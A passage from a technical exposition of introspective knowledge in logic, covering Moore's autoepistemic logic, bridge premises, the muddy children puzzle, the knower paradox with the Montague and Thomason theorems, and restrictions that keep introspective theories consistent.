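where G is an object-level sentence. For every H, a stable set contains either KH or ¬KH. If it contains one of the parts of the clause that begin with K or ¬K, the clause follows. If it contains none of them, it contains all their negations, so it contains the clause exactly when it contains G. Each H has fewer nested Ks than the clause, so we can repeat the argument until only object-level sentences remain.

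It also follows that no consistent stable set properly contains another, because an agent that comes to believe φ has to give up ¬Kφ.

By the theorem, the object-level beliefs an agent ends up with determine all its beliefs about its beliefs. These may not be the object-level beliefs it started with, so introspection can still add beliefs about the world. If A contains no K, it has exactly one expansion, whose object-level part consists of the object-level consequences of A, which is another conservativity result. If A contains K, the expansion can include other object-level beliefs. For example, the only object-level consequences of b → Kb are tautologies, yet its expansion contains ¬b. Once the agent believes ¬b, the theorem determines the rest of the expansion, but it doesn't explain how the agent came to believe ¬b.

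### Some small theories

Suppose the premises are "p or q" and p → Kp. For example, my keys are in my pocket or in my bag, and if they were in my pocket I would believe it, because I would feel them. If an expansion contained p, it would also contain Kp, and p would have to follow from the premises and the report. But p doesn't follow, because when p is false and q is true, both premises are true whatever the agent believes. So the expansion does not contain p. It therefore contains ¬Kp, which together with p → Kp gives ¬p. Then "p or q" gives q. Of the three worlds that "p or q" allows, only the one where p is false and q is true remains.

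The brother theory has p → Kp as its only premise, and its agent begins without any object-level information. The same argument shows that its expansion contains ¬Kp and hence ¬p.

Adding a bridge premise for every sentence would be rash. Suppose the agent accepts both p → Kp and ¬p → K¬p, and so considers itself fully informed about p. There are then two expansions. The agent believes p in one because it doesn't believe ¬p, and believes ¬p in the other because it doesn't believe p. This is a special case of one of Moore's examples, which has the premises ¬Kp → q and ¬Kq → p. In that example, the agent believes exactly one of p and q, but the premises don't favor either.

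The premise Kp → p also has two expansions. In one, the agent does not believe p, so the expansion contains ¬Kp. The premise is then trivially true, and the agent has no opinion about p. In the other, the agent believes p, so the expansion contains Kp, and p follows from Kp and the premise. This expansion also satisfies the equation, although the agent believes p only because it believes p.

Finally, let the only premise be p → K¬p. Someone who is always wrong about rain might say, "If it is raining, I believe that it isn't." Suppose E does not contain ¬p. Then it contains ¬K¬p. Together with the premise, that implies ¬p, so E must contain ¬p. Now suppose E contains ¬p. The report then contains K¬p, which makes the premise true whether or not p is. So ¬p no longer follows, and E can't contain it. There is therefore no expansion, as the course notes *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002) also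 state. The premise is consistent, and one person could truly assert it about another, but a fully introspective agent can't form a stable set of beliefs from it alone.

Denecker and colleagues compare this kind of theory to the liar sentence, "This sentence is false", and Kp → p to "This sentence is true". No sentence in Moore's logic refers to itself, since K is an operator. The circularity arises because the report has to be correct about a set of beliefs it helps to produce.

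Gelfond's *On Stratified Autoepistemic Theories* gives a condition that guarantees exactly one expansion. The premises must fall into layers, so that a premise mentions the agent's belief in p only if lower layers have already settled what the agent believes about p. For example, if the only premise is ¬Kp → q, the agent has no evidence for p, so it believes ¬Kp and concludes q. Gelfond proved that each layer is a conservative extension of the one below, so the agent can use its ignorance of p to learn about q, but not about p. The brother premise does not meet the condition, because the agent's ignorance of b settles b itself.

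### Beliefs that support themselves

An agent with the premise Kp → p can believe p without any evidence. If Kφ → φ is a premise for every sentence φ, the agent can justify any belief by first adopting it. Yet every stable set contains all of these conditionals. If φ is in the set, Kφ → φ follows from φ. If φ is not in the set, then ¬Kφ is, and the conditional follows from that. An ideal agent therefore always regards its beliefs as true, but Moore warns against letting it use this as a premise. Löb's theorem is the deductive parallel for agents whose K means provability.

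In *Modal logic for default reasoning*, Marek and Truszczyński prevent this circular reasoning by removing half of the report. The agent may still assume ¬Kφ for each φ it doesn't believe, but it may not assume Kφ for each φ it does believe. It has to derive φ first and then apply the rule from φ to Kφ. They call the solutions iterative expansions. With the premise Kp → p, the agent would need Kp to derive p and p to derive Kp, so the expansion containing p is ruled out. The only remaining expansion is the one in which the agent has no opinion about p.

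The brother argument still works, because the agent reasons from what it does not believe. We can rewrite its premise b → Kb as ¬Kb → ¬b. Marek and Truszczyński prove that if every premise has an object-level conclusion and only conditions of the form ¬Kφ, then every expansion is iterative. So the inference to ¬b involves no self-supporting belief.

Konolige had earlier proposed two other conditions. Under one of them, an expansion is moderately grounded if no other stable set containing the premises has a smaller object-level part. This condition also excludes the unwanted expansion of Kp → p, since an agent with no opinion about p believes less. But it still allows some circular beliefs. With the premises ¬Kp → q and Kp → p, the agent can believe q because it doesn't believe p, or believe p because it believes p. Neither set of object-level beliefs includes the other, so both are minimal.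 The agent that believes p can even argue for it: "If I did not believe p, I would notice this and conclude q. I don't believe q, so I must believe p, and therefore p is true."

Konolige's strong groundedness excludes this case, but whether premises have a strongly grounded expansion can depend on how we write them. The single premise p is logically equivalent to the pair Kp → p and ¬Kp → p, since p follows whether or not the agent believes it. According to Marek and Truszczyński, p has a strongly grounded expansion and the pair has none. Iterative expansions do not depend on the wording in this way, and they also exclude the self-supporting belief in p from the previous example. But they allow another kind of circular support. With the premise ¬K¬Kp → p, the agent may believe p because it does not believe that it doesn't believe p, so the belief still supports itself through two layers of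 negation.

Denecker and colleagues point out that self-supporting beliefs are sometimes reasonable. Patients who believe they will recover become optimistic, and the optimism helps them recover. Here Kp → p is true because the belief causes the fact. Moore's two expansions then describe two states a patient could be in, and a theory that allowed only the expansion without the belief would leave out the placebo effect.

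### If this is all I know

Levesque's operator O, for "all I know", expresses the same reasoning in a single sentence. In the earlier example, O(p or q), the formula inside O did not contain K. If the formula α in Oα contains K, Halpern and Lakemeyer still require the agent's possible worlds to be exactly those where α is true, but whether α is true in a world now depends on that set of worlds.

Take O(p → Kp), with one world where p is true and one where it is false. If the agent believed p, then p → Kp would be true in both worlds. The agent would have to consider both possible, and so wouldn't believe p, which is a contradiction. So the agent does not believe p, and p → Kp is true only in the world where p is false. The agent considers only that world possible, so it believes ¬p.

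This makes O(p → Kp) → K¬p a valid sentence. Belle and Lakemeyer (2010), in *Multi-Agent Only-Knowing Revisited*, regard the ability to reach such conclusions without fixed-point equations as the main benefit of Levesque's approach. The sentence remains valid if the agent learns p, because the agent then knows more than p → Kp, so O(p → Kp) is no longer true.

The sets of worlds that make Oα true correspond to Moore's expansions of α. O(Kp → p) is therefore true of two belief states, one in which the agent believes p and one in which it has no opinion about p. O(p → K¬p) is false in every situation. In Belle and Lakemeyer's multi-agent version, Alice can also use O to reason about Bob. If she knows everything his beliefs are based on, she can work out what he will conclude from his own ignorance.

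### Where bridge premises come from

The conclusion ¬b is only as reliable as b → Kb. Morbini and Schubert (2006), in *Towards Realistic Autocognitive Inference*, object that researchers have often relied on bridge premises nobody could justify. To conclude that pigs have no wings, a program might assume that if any kind of creature had wings, this would follow from what the program knows. One could justify this assumption only after learning about every kind of creature. Finding no wings in one's mental picture of a pig isn't enough either, because the picture might also lack an appendix, and one would hardly conclude from this that pigs don't have one.

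Their own, narrower premise is that if I am familiar with a natural kind, and that kind has a certain major body part, then I know that it does. Pigs are familiar and wings are a major body part, so someone who doesn't know of pigs having wings can infer that they have none. Most people are unfamiliar with thrips, which are tiny insects, so their right answer about whether thrips have wings is "I don't know". One can learn from experience that certain body parts are visible when present, which gives the premise some support.

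Morbini and Schubert ran the example in EPILOG, a reasoning program, which answered that pigs don't have wings. Concluding that Gerda, an individual pig, has no wings required a stronger premise. If "pigs have wings" means that all pigs have them, it can be false even if a few pigs do, and Gerda might be one of them. The researchers therefore gave the program the premise that it would know if even some members of a familiar kind had a certain major part.

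Another of their questions is whether the phone rang during a certain period. EPILOG had premises stating that it was within earshot throughout, was conscious and had normal hearing, that under these conditions it hears any phone that rings, and that it knows what it has heard. It didn't know of any ringing, so it concluded that the phone had not rung. These premises take the place of the assumption "If it had rung, I would know," which would be too simple. Morbini and Schubert suggest that an agent could justify the premise about consciousness in the same way, by reasoning that if it had been unconscious, it would know. But this needs another bridge premise, such as that the agent remembers falling asleep and waking up. Some of these premises must eventually rest on ordinary experience of how one's senses and memory work.

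Even carefully stated premises have exceptions. For example, a faulty phone may ring too softly, or the agent's memory may lapse. Morbini and Schubert propose treating the conclusions as highly probable, which makes the agent's introspection a kind of statistical evidence.

A belief set in Moore's logic contains all consequences of the agent's beliefs. To establish ¬Kb, the agent must show that b does not follow from those beliefs, and in first-order logic no procedure can do this in every case. People, however, usually recognize their ignorance at once. EPILOG therefore defines "know" differently, so that the program knows whatever a quick query of its knowledge base can find. This makes ¬Kb easy to check but requires a stronger bridge premise, that if I had an older brother, a quick search of my memory would reveal it. *Reasoning Situated in Time I* also deals with agents that have limited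 time, and describes a program that solves the brother problem in real time.

An agent must not prove bridge premises by introspection. The usual way to prove "if p, then q" is to assume p and derive q. Suppose a program assumes that pigs have wings by adding the sentence to its knowledge base, and then checks whether it knows that pigs have wings. The answer is yes, so it has apparently proved that if pigs had wings, it would know. The same steps work for every sentence, so the program could conclude that everything it doesn't know is false. Morbini and Schubert point out that this use of assumptions is unsound when a program can query itself. A program that starts with a justified bridge premise and finds that it does not know p can soundly infer ¬p.

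### Learning from someone else's ignorance

In the muddy children puzzle, one agent learns something from another's report of ignorance. Ann and Bob both have mud on their foreheads. Each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Their father tells them that at least one of them is muddy, and asks Ann whether she knows if she is. She truthfully answers that she doesn't. Bob can now infer that he is muddy.

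The father's announcement leaves three possible worlds.

| World | What Ann sees | Does Ann know whether she is muddy? |
|---|---|---|
| Both muddy | Bob is muddy | no |
| Only Ann muddy | Bob is clean | yes |
| Only Bob muddy | Bob is muddy | no |

If Bob were clean, Ann would see this and infer from their father's announcement that she was the muddy one. If Bob trusts her to make this inference, he can derive the bridge premise "If I am clean, Ann knows that she is muddy." Before Ann answers, Bob sees that she is muddy and considers two worlds possible, one where both are muddy and one where only Ann is. Her answer excludes the second.

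Ann also considers two worlds possible before she answers, but hers are the two where Bob is muddy. She doesn't know whether she is muddy in either of them, so her answer rules out neither. Likewise, an agent with negative introspection can't rule out any world by reporting its own ignorance, because that ignorance holds in every world it considers possible. If both children had said at the same time that they didn't know, each would have learned about their own forehead from the other's answer.

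Bob had to wait for Ann to report the knowledge that his bridge premise concerns, but Moore's premise is about his own beliefs, which were available to him all along. A fully introspective agent that accepts b → Kb and does not believe b has therefore already excluded the worlds where b is true. It would learn nothing from saying "I don't believe that I have an older brother", just as Ann learns nothing from her own answer. An ordinary person who has never thought about the question can still discover the conclusion by combining the two premises.

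### Whether the bridge premise already contained the fact

The bridge premise b → Kb in the brother argument does not literally contain the conclusion ¬b, so one cannot object on that ground that the agent learned nothing from introspection. The premise is also true if the agent has a brother and believes it, so ¬b does not follow from the premise alone. An agent with the premises b → Kb and b concludes nothing new from the conditional. Whether the conditional leads to ¬b depends on what else the agent believes, which the agent learns by introspection.

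In the brother argument, the bridge premise is like the knowledge that a thermometer works, and ¬Kb is like the reading. Someone who knows that the thermometer works still needs a reading to learn the temperature, and a reading is useless to someone who has no reason to trust the thermometer.

The objection is more serious if the agent accepts the bridge premise for the wrong reason. Since b → Kb is true whenever b is false, an agent might accept it only because it already believes ¬b, which would make the argument circular. Moore's argument requires independent support for the premise, for example that parents rarely hide a child from its siblings. One can know this without knowing whether one has a brother.

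Whether the agent "already knew" ¬b depends on which of the three readings we choose. If the agent knows just what it has written down, ¬b is new, though only trivially. If it knows whatever follows logically from its premises, then it already knew ¬b as long as those premises include b → Kb and ¬Kb, which together entail ¬b. But conservativity compares the enlarged theory with a theory about the world that has no axioms containing K. That theory does not entail ¬b, so the growth is genuine outer growth, unlike the case where we told the robot a block's position by adding K On(striped, floor) and factivity.

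The objection is right on the third reading, which concerns information in the agent's state. If the agent would have had memories of a brother had there been one, then the absence of those memories carried the information that there was no brother before the agent had a sentence to express it. With the bridge premise and introspection, the agent can state this information and use it in further reasoning.

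## Sentences about their own being known

Suppose the robot wants to report everything it does not know about the striped block in a single sentence, instead of one position at a time. The predicate approach allows this. A mechanical test can determine whether a sentence contains the name "striped", so an arithmetical formula can express this property. Bolander writes the formula as About(x, striped). Let φ be the sentence ∀x (About(x, striped) → ¬Kx), which means that the robot knows nothing about the striped block. The robot searches its knowledge, finds nothing about the block, and adds Kφ.

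By factivity, φ follows from Kφ. One instance of φ is About(φ, striped) → ¬Kφ. Since φ contains the name "striped", Q proves About(φ, striped), and ¬Kφ follows. This contradicts Kφ, so the robot's theory is inconsistent. The robot knew that it knew nothing about the block, which was itself knowledge about the block. Bolander compares this to the remark "I know only two things about Malaysia", which seems to express a third.

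If K means belief, so that factivity doesn't apply, the robot is merely mistaken, because its belief that it has no beliefs about the block is itself a belief about the block. The definition of About is also too broad because it covers tautologies. A robot that knows logic knows that if the striped block is on the floor, then it is on the floor, so φ is false even before the robot believes it. Bolander avoids the contradiction by redefining About, but the example shows how easily a sentence can refer to itself without anyone intending it.

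Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, gives a general reason why self-reference arises. If an agent can refer to all its own sentences and makes a statement about every one of them, that statement is one of them. Being careful with "every" does not prevent self-reference, because any theory that contains Q also has self-referential sentences of a much more specific kind.

### The diagonal lemma

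The logician Raymond Smullyan designed a formal language with a term that always denotes the sentence it occurs in, much like "this sentence" in English. First-order logic has no such term, but the diagonal lemma provides a substitute. For every formula γ(x) whose only free variable is x, there is a sentence β such that Q proves

β ↔ γ(β).

Here γ(β) is again shorthand for γ applied to the numeral that codes β. So β is provably equivalent to the statement that β has the property γ.

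To construct β, we need one operation on formulas. Take a formula with the free variable x, and replace x with the numeral that codes the formula itself. The result is a sentence, which we can call the diagonalization of the formula. A computer could carry out this operation, so there is an arithmetical formula D(x, y) for "y codes the diagonalization of formula number x". Now let α(x) be the formula

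∀y (D(x, y) → γ(y)),

which means that the diagonalization of formula number x has the property γ. Let β be the diagonalization of α, which is

∀y (D(α, y) → γ(y)).

This means that the diagonalization of α has the property γ. The diagonalization of α is β. Q can prove that D(α, y) is true of the code of β and nothing else, so it proves that β is equivalent to γ(β).

β does not contain the numeral for its own code. No sentence could, since that numeral has more symbols than the sentence does. Instead, β contains the numeral for α and a description of how to get from α to β.

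Most sentences of this kind are harmless. In the coding scheme introduced at the beginning, every expression has an even code. Q therefore proves β if γ(x) means "x is even" and refutes β if γ(x) means "x is odd". In both cases arithmetic settles whether β has the property. The construction uses only the coding and Q's ability to represent computable operations, both of which we gave the robot so that it could talk about its knowledge in general terms.

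### The knower sentence

If γ(x) is ¬Kx, the lemma gives a sentence β for which Q proves β ↔ ¬Kβ. This is the knower sentence, and β stands for it from here on.

The sentence β is equivalent to the statement that the agent does not know β. If the agent knew β, then β would be true by factivity, and so the agent would not know β. This is a contradiction, so the agent does not know β, and therefore β is true.

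It is odd but consistent for there to be a truth that the agent cannot know but someone else can. Factivity alone is even conservative, because we can expand any model of the old theory by letting K be true of no sentence. The knower paradox arises when the agent can follow the argument above, because it then comes to know β, which the argument showed to be impossible.

Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, discovered the knower paradox while working on the surprise exam. A teacher announces that there will be an exam next week, and that the students won't know on the morning of the exam that it is that day. The students reason that it can't be on Friday, since by then they would know. With Friday excluded, it can't be on Thursday either, and so on, until no day is left. Jerzak (2017), in *Non-Classical Knowledge*, explains that the knower paradox arises if we take the announcement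 to refer to itself, as the claim that either there will be such an exam or the students can't know this very announcement. Later writers dropped the exam and kept only the claim that the announcement can't be known. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* (2014) accordingly treats the knower paradox as a surprise test with zero days.

Kaplan and Montague used a sentence D that is equivalent to K¬D, or roughly "the agent knows that this sentence is false". De Vos, Verbrugge and Kooi (2023), in *Solutions to the Knower Paradox in the Light of Haack's Criteria*, set out the original derivation, which has three assumptions:

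1. If the agent knows ¬D, then ¬D is true.
2. The agent knows assumption 1.
3. If ¬D is derivable from assumption 1, and the agent knows assumption 1, then the agent knows ¬D.

If D were true, the agent would know ¬D, and ¬D would be true by assumption 1. So ¬D is derivable from assumption 1. By the other two assumptions, the agent then knows ¬D, which makes D true, a contradiction.

Since D is equivalent to K¬D, ¬D is equivalent to ¬K¬D, so ¬D is a knower sentence. The argument is the same as the informal one above, with the negation in a different place. But Kaplan and Montague's version shows how little the paradox requires, because each assumption concerns only D. To resolve the paradox, one has to say which assumption fails for D. It isn't enough to say that knowledge is not always closed under deduction, or that agents don't always know that their knowledge is true.

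### Four inconsistent theories

Bolander proves four theorems about the introspection axioms, all by reasoning about β. In each case, adding the listed schemes to Q for all sentences gives an inconsistent theory.

| Theorem | Schemes added to Q | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| Tarski | Kφ ↔ φ | The agent knows all truths and nothing else. |
| Montague (1963) | Factivity, known factivity, knowledge of logic and arithmetic, closure | The agent knows only truths, knows this about itself, and can reason. |
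| Thomason (1980) | Known factivity, knowledge of logic and arithmetic, closure, no contradictory beliefs, positive introspection | The agent can reason, has no contradictory beliefs, believes that its beliefs are true, and notices what it believes. |
| Bolander (2003) | Knowledge of logic and arithmetic, closure, no contradictory beliefs, positive introspection, negative introspection | The agent can reason, has no contradictory beliefs, and notices both what it believes and what it does not. |

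Tarski's theorem follows in one step. The scheme gives Kβ ↔ β, and the diagonal lemma gives β ↔ ¬Kβ, so Kβ ↔ ¬Kβ, a contradiction. When K is an operator, as in PA with S5, the same scheme doesn't lead to this contradiction, because the operator language has no sentence like β.

Bolander (2005) suggests that an introspective agent could easily end up with Tarski's scheme, Kφ ↔ φ for every φ. If the agent's beliefs about its own beliefs are correct, it believes that it believes φ exactly when it does believe φ, and Bolander takes an agent convinced of this to accept the scheme. But the scheme is much stronger than confidence in one's introspection, because it includes φ → Kφ. The agent would have to think that it believes every truth, including the truth about where the striped block is. Few people would want to build such an agent, so Tarski's theorem alone is not a major obstacle to introspection.

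Montague's theorem is a more serious obstacle, because each of its axioms seems reasonable for knowledge. Bolander's proof, slightly rearranged, is as follows.

| Line | Sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | β → ¬Kβ | Diagonal lemma |
| 2 | Kβ → β | Factivity |
| 3 | ¬Kβ | Lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K(β → ¬Kβ) | Knowledge of arithmetic, since Q proves line 1 |
| 5 | K(Kβ → β) | Known factivity |
| 6 | K((Kβ → β) → ((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ)) | Knowledge of logic |
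| 7 | K((β → ¬Kβ) → ¬Kβ) | Closure, from lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | K¬Kβ | Closure, from lines 4 and 7 |
| 9 | K(¬Kβ → β) | Knowledge of arithmetic and the diagonal lemma |
| 10 | Kβ | Closure, from lines 8 and 9 |

Lines 1 to 3 are our own argument that the agent does not know β. If it did, β would be true by line 2, and then by line 1 the agent would not know it. In lines 4 to 8, the agent goes through the same argument. It knows the two premises (lines 4 and 5) and the law of logic by which they imply ¬Kβ (line 6), so by two uses of closure it knows that it does not know β. The agent also knows the other half of the diagonal equivalence (line 9), so it infers β (line 10), which contradicts line 3.

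Gorbow (2023), in *A genuinely untyped solution to the knower paradoxes*, states Montague's theorem with only two assumptions besides PA: factivity and the rule of necessitation. The proof is even shorter. Factivity gives ¬Kβ, which is equivalent to β, so β is a theorem and necessitation gives Kβ, a contradiction. Necessitation makes closure and known factivity unnecessary as separate assumptions, because it applies to each instance of factivity and to everything derived from them. *A Note on Fixed Points in Justification Logics* points out that this version generalizes Tarski's theorem, because a predicate that satisfies Tarski's scheme also satisfies factivity and necessitation. The proofs also work if K is a formula of arithmetic instead of a new symbol, so no arithmetical formula, including Prov, can satisfy these axioms in a consistent theory.

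In Thomason's theorem, K means belief and factivity is not assumed. Lines 1 to 3 can no longer be derived, but lines 4 to 10 do not depend on them. The agent still believes β (line 10) and believes that it does not believe β (line 8). It is wrong about itself, but neither belief is the negation of the other. By positive introspection, Kβ implies KKβ, so the agent also believes that it believes β. It now believes both Kβ and ¬Kβ, which the ban on contradictory beliefs excludes.

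Bolander's theorem does not assume known factivity either, so the agent need not think that its beliefs are true. Line 4 is still available, and closure turns it into Kβ → K¬Kβ. Positive introspection gives Kβ → KKβ. So if the agent believed β, it would have contradictory beliefs, and the ban on these gives ¬Kβ. Negative introspection makes the agent aware of this, so K¬Kβ. Lines 9 and 10 then give Kβ, which contradicts ¬Kβ. The ban on contradictory beliefs replaces factivity in showing that the agent does not believe β, and negative introspection replaces known factivity in making the agent aware of it.

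Bolander's axioms are roughly those of KD45, which the possible-worlds proof shows are harmless when K is an operator and the theory about the world is propositional. The difference again comes from β. An agent in Moore's autoepistemic logic would have similar trouble with the premise p ↔ ¬Kp. If it did not believe p, it would notice this and infer p, and if it did believe p, it would notice that and infer ¬p. So this premise has no stable expansion. We could remove it, but we can't remove β ↔ ¬Kβ, because that is a theorem of Q.

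### What the robot can now prove about its blocks

Every sentence follows from a contradiction. Given Kβ, we can infer "Kβ or the striped block is on the floor", and from ¬Kβ we can then infer that the block is on the floor. We can infer in the same way that it is not on the floor. An inconsistent theory therefore proves every object-level sentence, which is the greatest outer growth possible. But the robot learns nothing from this, since the theory would prove the same sentences wherever the block was.

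By the argument from separate vocabularies, any consistent selection from the six introspection axioms other than factivity proves nothing new about the blocks. An inconsistent selection, such as Thomason's axioms or Bolander's, proves every statement about the blocks.

Richmond Thomason's 1980 conclusion was weaker than the theorem in the table. Thomason did not assume that the agent has no contradictory beliefs, and concluded only that the agent believes everything. We already have KKβ and K¬Kβ. For any sentence φ, the agent also believes the law of logic Kβ → (¬Kβ → φ), so applying closure twice gives Kφ. The theory therefore proves that the robot believes that the striped block is on the floor, that it is on the white block, and that it is on neither.

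Without the ban on contradictory beliefs, the theory is still consistent. Alexander's agent that "knows everything" satisfies all of Thomason's remaining axioms in any model of the robot's old theory, so the new theory proves no new object-level sentence, even though it proves that the robot believes every sentence. On the external view, the theory is an outsider's description of the robot, and the outsider can still use it to reason about the blocks. But those beliefs are useless to the robot, because they include every possible arrangement of the blocks. If we add factivity, each of these beliefs becomes a theorem, and the outsider's theory is inconsistent too.

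### Which premise to give up

Sixty years of discussion have not produced an agreed solution. De Vos and colleagues report that the main point of agreement is that knowledge implies truth. They judge proposed solutions by three criteria from the philosopher Susan Haack. A solution should provide a consistent theory, give a reason other than the paradox for rejecting a premise, and block the related paradoxes without blocking reasoning we want to keep.

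The debate has mostly been about closure and known factivity. Real reasoners do not know all the consequences of what they know. A common argument is that even ideal reasoners might not, because risks accumulate. An author may know each claim in a long book without knowing that the whole book is free of errors. But Jerzak shows that the paradox needs only one use of closure, with one premise. Lines 1 to 3 of the proof derive ¬Kβ, and hence β, from Kβ → β and arithmetic alone. An agent that knows Kβ → β therefore has to draw only one conclusion from one thing it knows, so risks do not accumulate.

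In 1998 Stephen Maitzen argued for rejecting epistemic closure. Cross (2001), in *The Paradox of the Knower without Epistemic Closure*, replied with a version of the paradox that does not assume closure, and used it to undercut an argument against closure. We can build such a version by defining a predicate K′, where K′φ means that φ follows from something the agent knows. If ψ follows from φ, then K′ψ follows from K′φ by definition, whether or not the agent's knowledge is closed. The diagonal lemma supplies a knower sentence for K′, and a contradiction follows if K′ is factive and the agent knows that it is.

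The factivity of K′ is a further assumption, because the scheme Kφ → φ covers one sentence at a time, whereas K′φ means only that φ follows from some known sentence, without specifying which. According to de Vos and colleagues, the later dispute between Cross and Gabriel Uzquiano concerned an assumption in Cross's version. Uzquiano suggested in 2004 that closure might be the source of the paradox after all.

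Giving up closure has another advantage for an introspective agent, because it blocks Montague's, Thomason's and Bolander's proofs, which all use closure. Giving up known factivity does not affect Bolander's theorem, which does not assume it. But an agent without any form of closure can't infer from the facts it knows that the black block is not on the dotted one, and closure was added to make that inference possible. By Haack's third criterion, giving up closure is too broad a solution.

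Cross preferred to give up known factivity. *Strengthening Consistency Results in Modal Logic* (2023) confirms, for a propositional version of the paradox in which self-reference is an axiom, that the theory is consistent if we weaken known factivity and leave factivity itself unchanged. The logic must not include unrestricted necessitation, which would make factivity known again. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (2011) also counts against known factivity, since it includes a proof that a machine can't know both its own program and that its knowledge is true.

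The obvious objection is that factivity is part of what "know" means, so anyone who has thought about knowledge should be able to know it. Jerzak sees no difficulty in imagining an agent who has studied epistemology and knows any given instance. But the instance that causes the trouble, Kβ → β, is equivalent to the knower sentence β. Q proves that Kβ → β implies β, and the converse is trivial. The instance looks like a platitude only because it has the same form as the harmless ones. The equivalence makes it less strange that the agent can't know this instance, but it doesn't explain why an agent that accepts factivity on general grounds should make an exception here.

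The answer may depend on what kind of knowledge K stands for. *The Paradox of the Knower revisited* asks whether the paradox concerns a "thin" notion, separate from evidence and justification, or a "thick" one closer to mathematical provability. On the thick reading, Löb's theorem gives an independent reason to doubt known factivity, since it implies that a consistent theory can't prove every instance of its own proof-theoretic reflection principle.

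Hardly anyone wants to give up the factivity of knowledge. Ahrenbach points out that doing so would allow someone to know a false proposition, which goes against the whole history of Western philosophy. Giving up factivity would also not be enough for belief, as Thomason's and Bolander's theorems show. Gorbow keeps factivity but expresses it through a truth predicate, as "every sentence the agent knows is true", and obtains a consistent theory with both closure and necessitation.

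Jerzak's own proposal keeps factivity, known factivity and closure, but changes the logic. Sentences can have the value 1, ½ or 0, and β gets ½. In classical logic, if assuming Kβ leads to a contradiction, we may conclude ¬Kβ. In Jerzak's logic this step is invalid, since Kβ and its negation might both have the value ½. Line 3 of the proof therefore does not follow, and neither does the agent's version of it in line 8. The change has a serious drawback for an agent that also has to reason about blocks, because "if p, then p", read as "not p, or p", is no longer a law. It still holds for any p with the value 1 or 0, so the agent can reason about ordinary sentences as before. Jerzak finds the proposal convincing for natural language, but thinks that for mathematical theories it depends on unresolved questions about what idealized reasoners could prove.

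Many researchers in artificial intelligence concluded from the theorems that K should be an operator, and Bolander thinks this explains why operators remain so common. In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower* (1993), Grim argued that using operators is not enough to escape the paradox. Jerzak also points out that adding suitable equivalences as axioms can force self-reference on an operator language. So an operator is safe only as long as the rest of the language can't produce a sentence like β. In 2003 Bolander kept classical logic and, for their expressive power, predicates, and looked for a way to withhold the introspection axioms from the troublesome sentences.

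## Restrictions that restore consistency

Logicians can avoid the contradiction from the knower sentence by restricting where K can occur, limiting which sentences the introspection axioms cover, or changing the axioms themselves. They usually check that the restricted theory is consistent, but a consistent theory may still prove new object-level sentences.

Suppose a robot has exactly two beliefs. It believes p, that the striped block is on the floor, and S, that at least one of its beliefs is false. Formally, S is ∃x (Kx ∧ ¬True(x)), where Kx means that the robot believes x. An observer's theory about the blocks neither proves nor refutes p. The observer adds an axiom listing p and S as the robot's only beliefs, along with the axioms True(p) ↔ p and True(S) ↔ S.

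The enlarged theory is consistent. In a model where the block is not on the floor, p is false, so S is true and all the axioms hold. But if p is true, S is the only belief that could be false, so S is true if and only if it is false. This is a contradiction, so the theory proves ¬p. The observer has apparently inferred from a list of the robot's beliefs that the block is not on the floor.

A single model of the enlarged theory shows only that the theory is consistent. The theory is not conservative, because it proves ¬p, and so no model of the old theory in which p is true can be expanded to a model of the enlarged one. To prove conservativity with models, we have to expand every model of the old theory.

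### Keeping K as an operator

The oldest remedy is to keep K as an operator. The result is an ordinary modal language with no knower sentence. The agent keeps factivity, closure and both introspection axioms, and the deletion proof shows that these are conservative.

Bolander, who now prefers operators, gave Muehlhauser another reason for using them. Operators sort knowledge into explicit levels, from knowledge about the blocks to knowledge about that knowledge, and so on. Human reasoning seems to have levels too. In false-belief tasks, children master the second level at around 4 and the third at 7 or 8, and even adults seldom go beyond the fourth. Operators make it fairly easy to limit an agent to a given depth. Such an agent can't solve the muddy children puzzle if there are more children than its limit, but Bolander thinks it could still manage quite advanced introspection.

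Perlis (1988), in *Languages with Self-Reference II*, argued that operators have no advantage once the language is as expressive as an agent needs. Agents that use language have to talk about expressions and about changing them, as in "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr. Smith', I would have known whom you meant." General rules about such changes require variables that range over expressions. Perlis therefore extended S5 with names for sentences, a substitution function and a predicate True. By Tarski's theorem, True(φ) ↔ φ can't hold for every φ, so Perlis used a weaker scheme that was already known to be consistent. It differs from True(φ) ↔ φ only where a negation stands directly in front of True.

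The result is inconsistent. K is still an operator, but K True(x) is a formula with a free variable, so we can apply the diagonal construction to ¬K True(x). This gives a sentence ρ equivalent to ¬K True(ρ). The negation in ρ stands in front of K, not in front of True, so True(ρ) ↔ ρ is a theorem. By necessitation the agent knows this equivalence, and by closure it knows True(ρ) exactly when it knows ρ. So ρ is equivalent to ¬Kρ, which makes it a knower sentence. Factivity and necessitation then lead to a contradiction as before.

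This doesn't affect a robot that only reports on particular sentences about blocks. One could also prevent the proof by exempting the truth axioms from necessitation, so that the agent need not know them. But K and True together can express what a predicate K would, so an agent given a truth predicate to generalize about its beliefs may also be able to form the knower sentence.

### Regular sentences

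In 1988, Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept the predicate and restricted the axioms to sentences they called regular. In Bolander's version of the definition, every atomic formula without K is regular, and so are negations, conjunctions and generalizations of regular formulas. If φ is regular, so is K⌜φ⌝, where ⌜φ⌝ is the numeral that codes φ. No formula that contains Kx is regular.

The introspection axioms cover only regular sentences, though the agent's language still contains others. For example, K¬K On(striped, white) is regular, but the knower sentence isn't, because it has the form ∀y (D(α, y) → ¬Ky), in which K applies to a variable. With this restriction, both Montague's and Thomason's axioms are consistent.

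Des Rivières and Levesque proved this by translating modal logic into predicate logic. The translation φ* of a modal sentence φ replaces each operator K with the predicate K applied to a code, working from the inside out, so KKp becomes K⌜K⌜p⌝⌝. A modal theory proves φ if and only if the corresponding predicate theory, with its axioms restricted to regular sentences, proves φ*. Roughly, the left-to-right direction holds because modal axioms translate into regular instances of the predicate axioms. For the right-to-left direction, we can turn a possible-worlds model into models of the predicate theory. In each world, we let the predicate K be true of the code of φ* whenever the agent knows φ there. Then if φ is false in some world, so is φ*.

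An object-level sentence ψ contains no K, so the translation leaves it unchanged. If the restricted predicate theory proves ψ, the modal theory therefore proves ψ too. The modal theory is conservative over the old theory T, so T also proves ψ. The restricted axioms are thus conservative as well as consistent.

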